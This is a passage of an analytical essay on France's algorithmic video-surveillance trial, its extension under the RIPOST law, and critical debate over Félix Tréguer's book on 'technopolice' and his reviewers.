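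Parliament revived the trial in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games, which France will host. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee argued that the first trial had been too rushed to produce definitive conclusions, and that another late start would have the same effect. That is a reasonable reading of the evaluation. But inconclusive results led to more testing, and good results would presumably have led to adoption, so it is hard to see what would have ended the trial. The new end date also made little sense, because it fell two years before the Games that were supposed to justify the renewal.

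In July 2026 a joint committee of both houses agreed on the text of the RIPOST bill, set out in the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l'ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026). Article 19 extends the software trial to 31 December 2030. The heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* refers to both an extension and a "widening" of the trial. Police may now also use the software in and around buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places go on the list.

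How long an authorisation lasts depends on the place:

- one month, renewable, for events;
- up to three months, renewable, for sites at risk because of exceptional circumstances;
- as long as the permit for the cameras themselves, for sites at permanent risk.

La Quadrature du Net warns that the three-month authorisations could become almost permanent through renewal. The text allows even longer use at permanently exposed sites, where a camera permit can run for five years and no renewal would be needed before the trial ends. However, the committee included the Council's 2023 safeguard, which requires the authorities to suspend an authorisation once its conditions are no longer met.

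The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events. The new text also covers "events" in general if their size or circumstances put them at particular risk. An opposition amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website would have barred the software from political, trade-union and protest gatherings, but the joint committee's Article 19 contains no such exclusion.

According to La Quadrature, the Constitutional Council upheld almost the whole law in decision 2026-915 DC, and Article 19 became Article 50. In September 2026 the association still did not know which sites the minister would choose, or whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

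The prediction has held up well. Parliament extended the trial twice and approved the wider version before the renewed trial could have produced a serious evaluation. This doesn't establish that anyone planned the expansion from the start. The Council's ruling interrupted the sequence, and successive governments that each used the nearest available bill would have produced much the same result.

RIPOST keeps the 2023 ban on biometric processing, and the joint committee rejected an amendment by Paul Midy, a member of the president's party, that would have legalised the software in supermarkets. Midy's separate bill to do so passed the Assemblée nationale but then stalled. The Olympic trial has nevertheless become a model for that bill. One amendment in the Assemblée nationale copies the trial's safeguards for the shop scheme, and another would present the whole scheme as an experiment lasting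 until the end of 2031.

RIPOST contains two more experiments. One lets motorway operators put cameras on their vehicles for five years, with software that analyses the speed and path of traffic but no facial recognition. The other gives private security guards body cameras for three years. The government must send Parliament an evaluation of each trial before it ends.

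## The book's political conclusions and their reception

The repeated extension of the Olympic trial supports Tréguer's account of how surveillance powers spread. He also draws much broader conclusions about anonymity, capitalism and the nature of the state.

### Permanent identity checks

For the first of these conclusions, Tréguer starts from a 2019 research note in which a gendarmerie colonel wrote that facial recognition would make identity checks "permanent and universal" (p. 32). Tréguer adds that anyone who showed their face in public would in effect be wearing a "forgery-proof ID card", which the authorities could check at any time (p. 36). Le Mauff calls this a modern version of Foucault's panopticon. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon in the late eighteenth century as a prison with cells in a ring around a central tower. Prisoners could not tell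 whether a guard in the tower was watching, so they would behave as if one always was. Foucault took this as a model of how modern societies discipline people.

In *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*, a 2025 op-ed separate from the book, Tréguer recalls hearing the colonel present his note to police officials, prefects, scientists and industrialists. The colonel saw permanent checks as an advantage because, if the algorithms were unbiased, checking everyone could end the long controversy over racial profiling. But officers would still choose whom to act against.

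Tréguer argues that most of the equipment for permanent checks already exists. He counts about 90,000 cameras on public streets and roads, matching software from companies such as Idemia, and several photo databases, including TES, which covers everyone with a French identity card or passport. But he says police may legally search only the TAJ by face, and only after the fact in criminal investigations. Permanent checks would need a new law, and in May 2025 Gérald Darmanin, the justice minister, announced a working group to prepare one.

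The comparison with the panopticon is inexact. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know about the tower, whereas the colonel praised facial recognition for making control invisible. People who don't notice they are being checked have no reason to change their behaviour. Another passage from *Discipline and Punish*, which Tréguer quotes in the op-ed, fits better because police who go unnoticed can still control people by finding them. In it, Foucault describes the police as "the instrument of permanent, exhaustive, omnipresent surveillance", able to see everything as long as they stay invisible.

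The cameras could discipline people even if the software worked badly, just as an empty watchtower could, so the false alarms at the Olympics don't refute the claim that they do. But supporting that claim would require evidence that people behave differently in streets with these cameras, and Le Mauff mentions no such evidence in the book. Finding people does require software that works, and the searches on police phones are better evidence for that kind of control.

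### From the Safe City to totalitarianism

Tréguer describes Safe City projects as part of a technocratic plan for "shielding neoliberal capitalism" from the social and ecological crises it keeps producing (p. 64). As Le Mauff summarises the argument, politicians, notably in the Socialist Party, have recast social problems as security problems since the 1990s. They treat anger and revolt as bad behaviour for the police to punish. Urban management and policing form a "continuum" (p. 91), and even local politicians who opposed more cameras end up adopting the new tools. Marseille's left-wing city government, for example, promised a moratorium and then defended the video contract in court.

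The evidence for Tréguer's claim that these systems are meant to protect capitalism is circumstantial. Marseille's observatory mapped the routes and times of demonstrations, and the RIPOST law does not exclude protests from the software trial. But Marseille also wanted software to spot graffiti and illegal dumping. A system can help a government contain unrest even if nobody built it for that purpose.

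Tréguer offers a more concrete economic explanation in an earlier book chapter, *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus ?* (2022), which links the automation of state bureaucracies to cuts in public employment. The French tax authority, for example, was testing software that looks for fraud on social media after losing more than a quarter of its roughly 12,000 audit posts. A consultant he quotes said the recurring assignments were surveillance and staff "rationalisation". If Tréguer is right, governments buy software partly because it costs less than people. This explanation is much easier to check than the existence of a plan to protect capitalism.

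Tréguer concludes that technopolice is "tending towards totalitarianism" (p. 183). He traces it to *raison d'État* (pp. 63–73), the doctrine that a state may set aside ordinary law and morality to preserve itself. He also reinterprets the frontispiece of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which shows a giant ruler made up of tiny people.

The 2022 chapter contains a fuller argument about totalitarian tendencies, though it concerns bureaucracy in general. Tréguer argues that large bureaucracies can be oppressive, but that the people inside them partly limit this by adapting rules to individual cases and occasionally by disobeying or leaking a document. An automated system does none of these things. He quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy nobody is left to argue with. He concedes that research on how computers affect officials' discretion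 has had mixed results.

French police technology is still far from that point. Operators judged the alerts in the Olympic trial, and officers decide whom to photograph with their phones. In *The Ambivalence of Surveillance*, an introduction to the English translation of Tréguer's earlier essay, Saxby (2024) shares much of his outlook but writes that automation is "never totalising". Cameras break, towns forget to switch them on, and judges still interpret the pictures. She does not find this reassuring. After the riots of June 2023, she writes, fast-track courts convicted many people on flimsy evidence from street cameras and phone locations. Human judges did not protect those defendants, so Tréguer may be expecting too much of human discretion.

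Tréguer opens that earlier essay with Aldous Huxley's 1946 remark that liberty had once depended largely on "governmental inefficiency". Saxby's broken cameras suggest that liberty still depends partly on such inefficiency.

### Le Mauff's paradox

Le Mauff's review in the online journal *La Vie des idées* is favourable. He likes the blend of investigation and analysis and finds the theoretical passages illuminating. He thinks the reference to Foucault works, though he calls it expected. He does not dispute any of the book's facts.

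Le Mauff's main objection is to the book's conclusion. Tréguer writes that the French state is trading away its legal sovereignty by relaxing rules to suit industry, but he also derives technopolice from *raison d'État* and sees it becoming totalitarian. Le Mauff finds this "somewhat paradoxical", because the book does not explain how the state can lose sovereignty while its police gain so much power. *Panoptique pour tous*, the French original, makes the objection clearer by using *raison d'État* where the English translation has only "state policy". The translation also softens the book's "hold up" of public research money to a "capture".

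Le Mauff proposes to resolve the paradox by developing the book's reference to Carl Schmitt (p. 174). In 1932 Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished between two kinds of "total" state. A state that is total in quantity intervenes everywhere in society. A state that is total in "quality and energy" concentrates on keeping order and leaves business largely free. Hermann Heller, a socialist jurist, attacked the second idea as "authoritarian liberalism". Drawing on the political scientist Antoine Vauchez, Le Mauff adds that a "counterculture of government" leads the state to deregulate itself and to divide its authority among bodies with narrower mandates, so companies do not simply force deregulation on it.

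This removes the contradiction, since a government can relax its control over companies while increasing its control over people in the street. But the contradiction was smaller than it looked, because Parliament is exercising its sovereignty when it relaxes privacy rules for the police. Doing so removes a limit on state power, so the police unsurprisingly become stronger. The state loses control in a stricter sense only where it comes to depend on foreign suppliers, as it might with Briefcam.

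Authoritarian liberalism also fits France imperfectly. Schmitt's strong state keeps out of the economy, whereas the French state subsidises research and invests in trials through Bpifrance. The concept also does not justify the book's strongest word, "totalitarian", which most readers take to mean trying to control the whole of life. A state that polices disorder and otherwise leaves people to the market is authoritarian, but it is not attempting that degree of control. Le Mauff himself ends with a milder phrase, an "authoritarian spiral".

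### Refusal or regulation

Tréguer prefers refusing these systems to regulating them because he thinks earlier safeguards made computers acceptable without containing them. He makes this argument in the 2022 chapter, which covers the whole state and not just the police. In the 1970s, plans to computerise the French administration met with strikes and scandals over secret files. As a compromise, the government passed a 1978 law that protected personal data and created the CNIL, and another that gave citizens access to administrative documents. Tréguer argues that the same remedies are now returning for AI. Various bodies published more than seventy AI ethics charters between 2016 and 2019.

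He gives several reasons why safeguards fail:

- New technology creates a demand for its use, and Parliament later legalises what once seemed unacceptable.
- Parliament can weaken a guarantee, as it did in 2018 with the ban on fully automated administrative decisions.
- Officials who have the final say tend to follow the software because it seems objective.
- Secrecy defeats transparency. In 2019 the Conseil d'État ruled that the "local" algorithms of Parcoursup, the university admissions platform, were not open to disclosure.
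- Judges can use procedural rules to avoid deciding whether a practice is lawful.

Later events support some of Tréguer's argument. The Marseille court's 2023 ruling, for instance, did not settle whether the software was lawful. The evidence on whether officials defer to software is mixed. The deportation order against the young Roma woman suggests that officials trusted a poor match, but officers at the Cannes film festival acted on none of the alarms they reviewed.

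The chapter is too harsh on the 1978 compromise. Tréguer's own investigation in Marseille began with a request for administrative documents, and the CNIL's objections helped stop the microphones in Saint-Étienne.

Tréguer also objects that arguing about procedure leaves out the question of whether to have the system at all. A member of parliament who supported police drones under legal guarantees described his own approach as looking for "reasonable accommodations", or "yes, but". Tréguer replies that after forty years of disappointing results, it is time to apply the precautionary principle and join those who reject the "digital state" altogether.

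However, refusal also depends on law. La Quadrature du Net's *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d’identité* (2026) combines a call for a total ban on facial recognition with a guide to what the police may do during an identity check. Parliament could repeal a ban, just as it can weaken safeguards, but a ban is simpler to enforce because nobody has to judge whether each use is proportionate. The Olympic trial gives some support to this view, since Parliament widened the conditions for using the software but kept the ban on biometric processing.

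Political promises have not lasted as long. In late 2022 the sports minister told Parliament that the government did not want biometric identification "either now or in the future". Darmanin, who was interior minister when the sports minister said this, announced his working group less than three years later.

Tréguer makes another argument for refusal in the op-ed. He and a colleague told the officials at the 2019 meeting that their grandparents could not have hidden for long, or organised resistance to the Nazis, in a world full of facial recognition. This is his best argument because it does not depend on present abuses. A future government would inherit the equipment and could abolish the safeguards. But it would also inherit phone records and ordinary identity files, so he needs a further reason for singling out faces. The most likely reason is that people can avoid being tracked through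 their phones by leaving them at home.

### An attack from the anti-industrial left

On 27 June 2022, two years before the book came out, two other critics of technology, Tomjo and Marius Blouin, accused La Quadrature of relying too much on the law. Their text, *Technopolice : L'escroquerie du citoyennisme numérique* ("the swindle of digital citizenism"), is on the website of Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that opposes industrial technology in general. It attacked both the association and its Technopolice campaign, which was then touring northern France to recruit people for a collective complaint.

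Tomjo and Blouin call laws on technology "scraps of paper" that help make the technology acceptable. They compare La Quadrature to trade unionists who offer many suggestions for running the company better. They point instead to the movements against 5G and Linky, the French smart electricity meter, which attacked the infrastructure itself. But neither movement stopped the rollout it opposed, so this approach has a weaker record than the legal one they dismiss.

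They also dispute the campaign's use of the word "technopolice". "Police" once meant the orderly government of a city, so they apply "technopolice" to the technological organisation of all urban life, with security as a minor part. SNCF, for instance, analyses images to find faults in its tracks as well as to respond to accidents on platforms. Le Platane and Garcia repeated the criticism in August 2025 in *Marseille, tête de réseau global (6)*, using the Sugiton cove near Marseille as an example. Visitors to the cove must book online and show a QR code. The two writers object less to the scan than to the thinking that turned a piece of nature into a managed leisure park. They name Tréguer and cite his book in a footnote but do not discuss its argument.

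The charge of legalism does not fit Tréguer very well, since he argued in his own chapter the same year that safeguards mainly serve to make technology acceptable. The disagreement about scope is more serious. La Quadrature wants a different digital world, with decentralised networks and tools that protect people from surveillance, while its critics want to stop computerisation. Their objection also exposes a gap in the book's argument. If the Safe City exists to protect capitalism from its own crises, banning facial recognition would leave both in place.

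### Other coverage

Le Mauff's review appears to be the only full one readily available, although the national dailies may have published others. Most of the remaining material is by Tréguer, people introducing his other work or organisations hosting him. This material is largely sympathetic, and none of it comes from a police officer or supplier who has read the book and disagrees.

According to the publicity for a talk Tréguer gave at Grenoble École de Management, a business school, a main political function of these technologies is to "re-legitimize police action" by creating an illusion of efficiency and good management. The claim is worth testing because, if true, it would help explain why weak tools stay in use. The same page cites French studies in which surveillance footage provided useful evidence in only 1.13% to 3% of investigations. But those figures are for surveillance footage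 in general, and supporters could use them to argue for software that searches the recordings nobody has time to watch.
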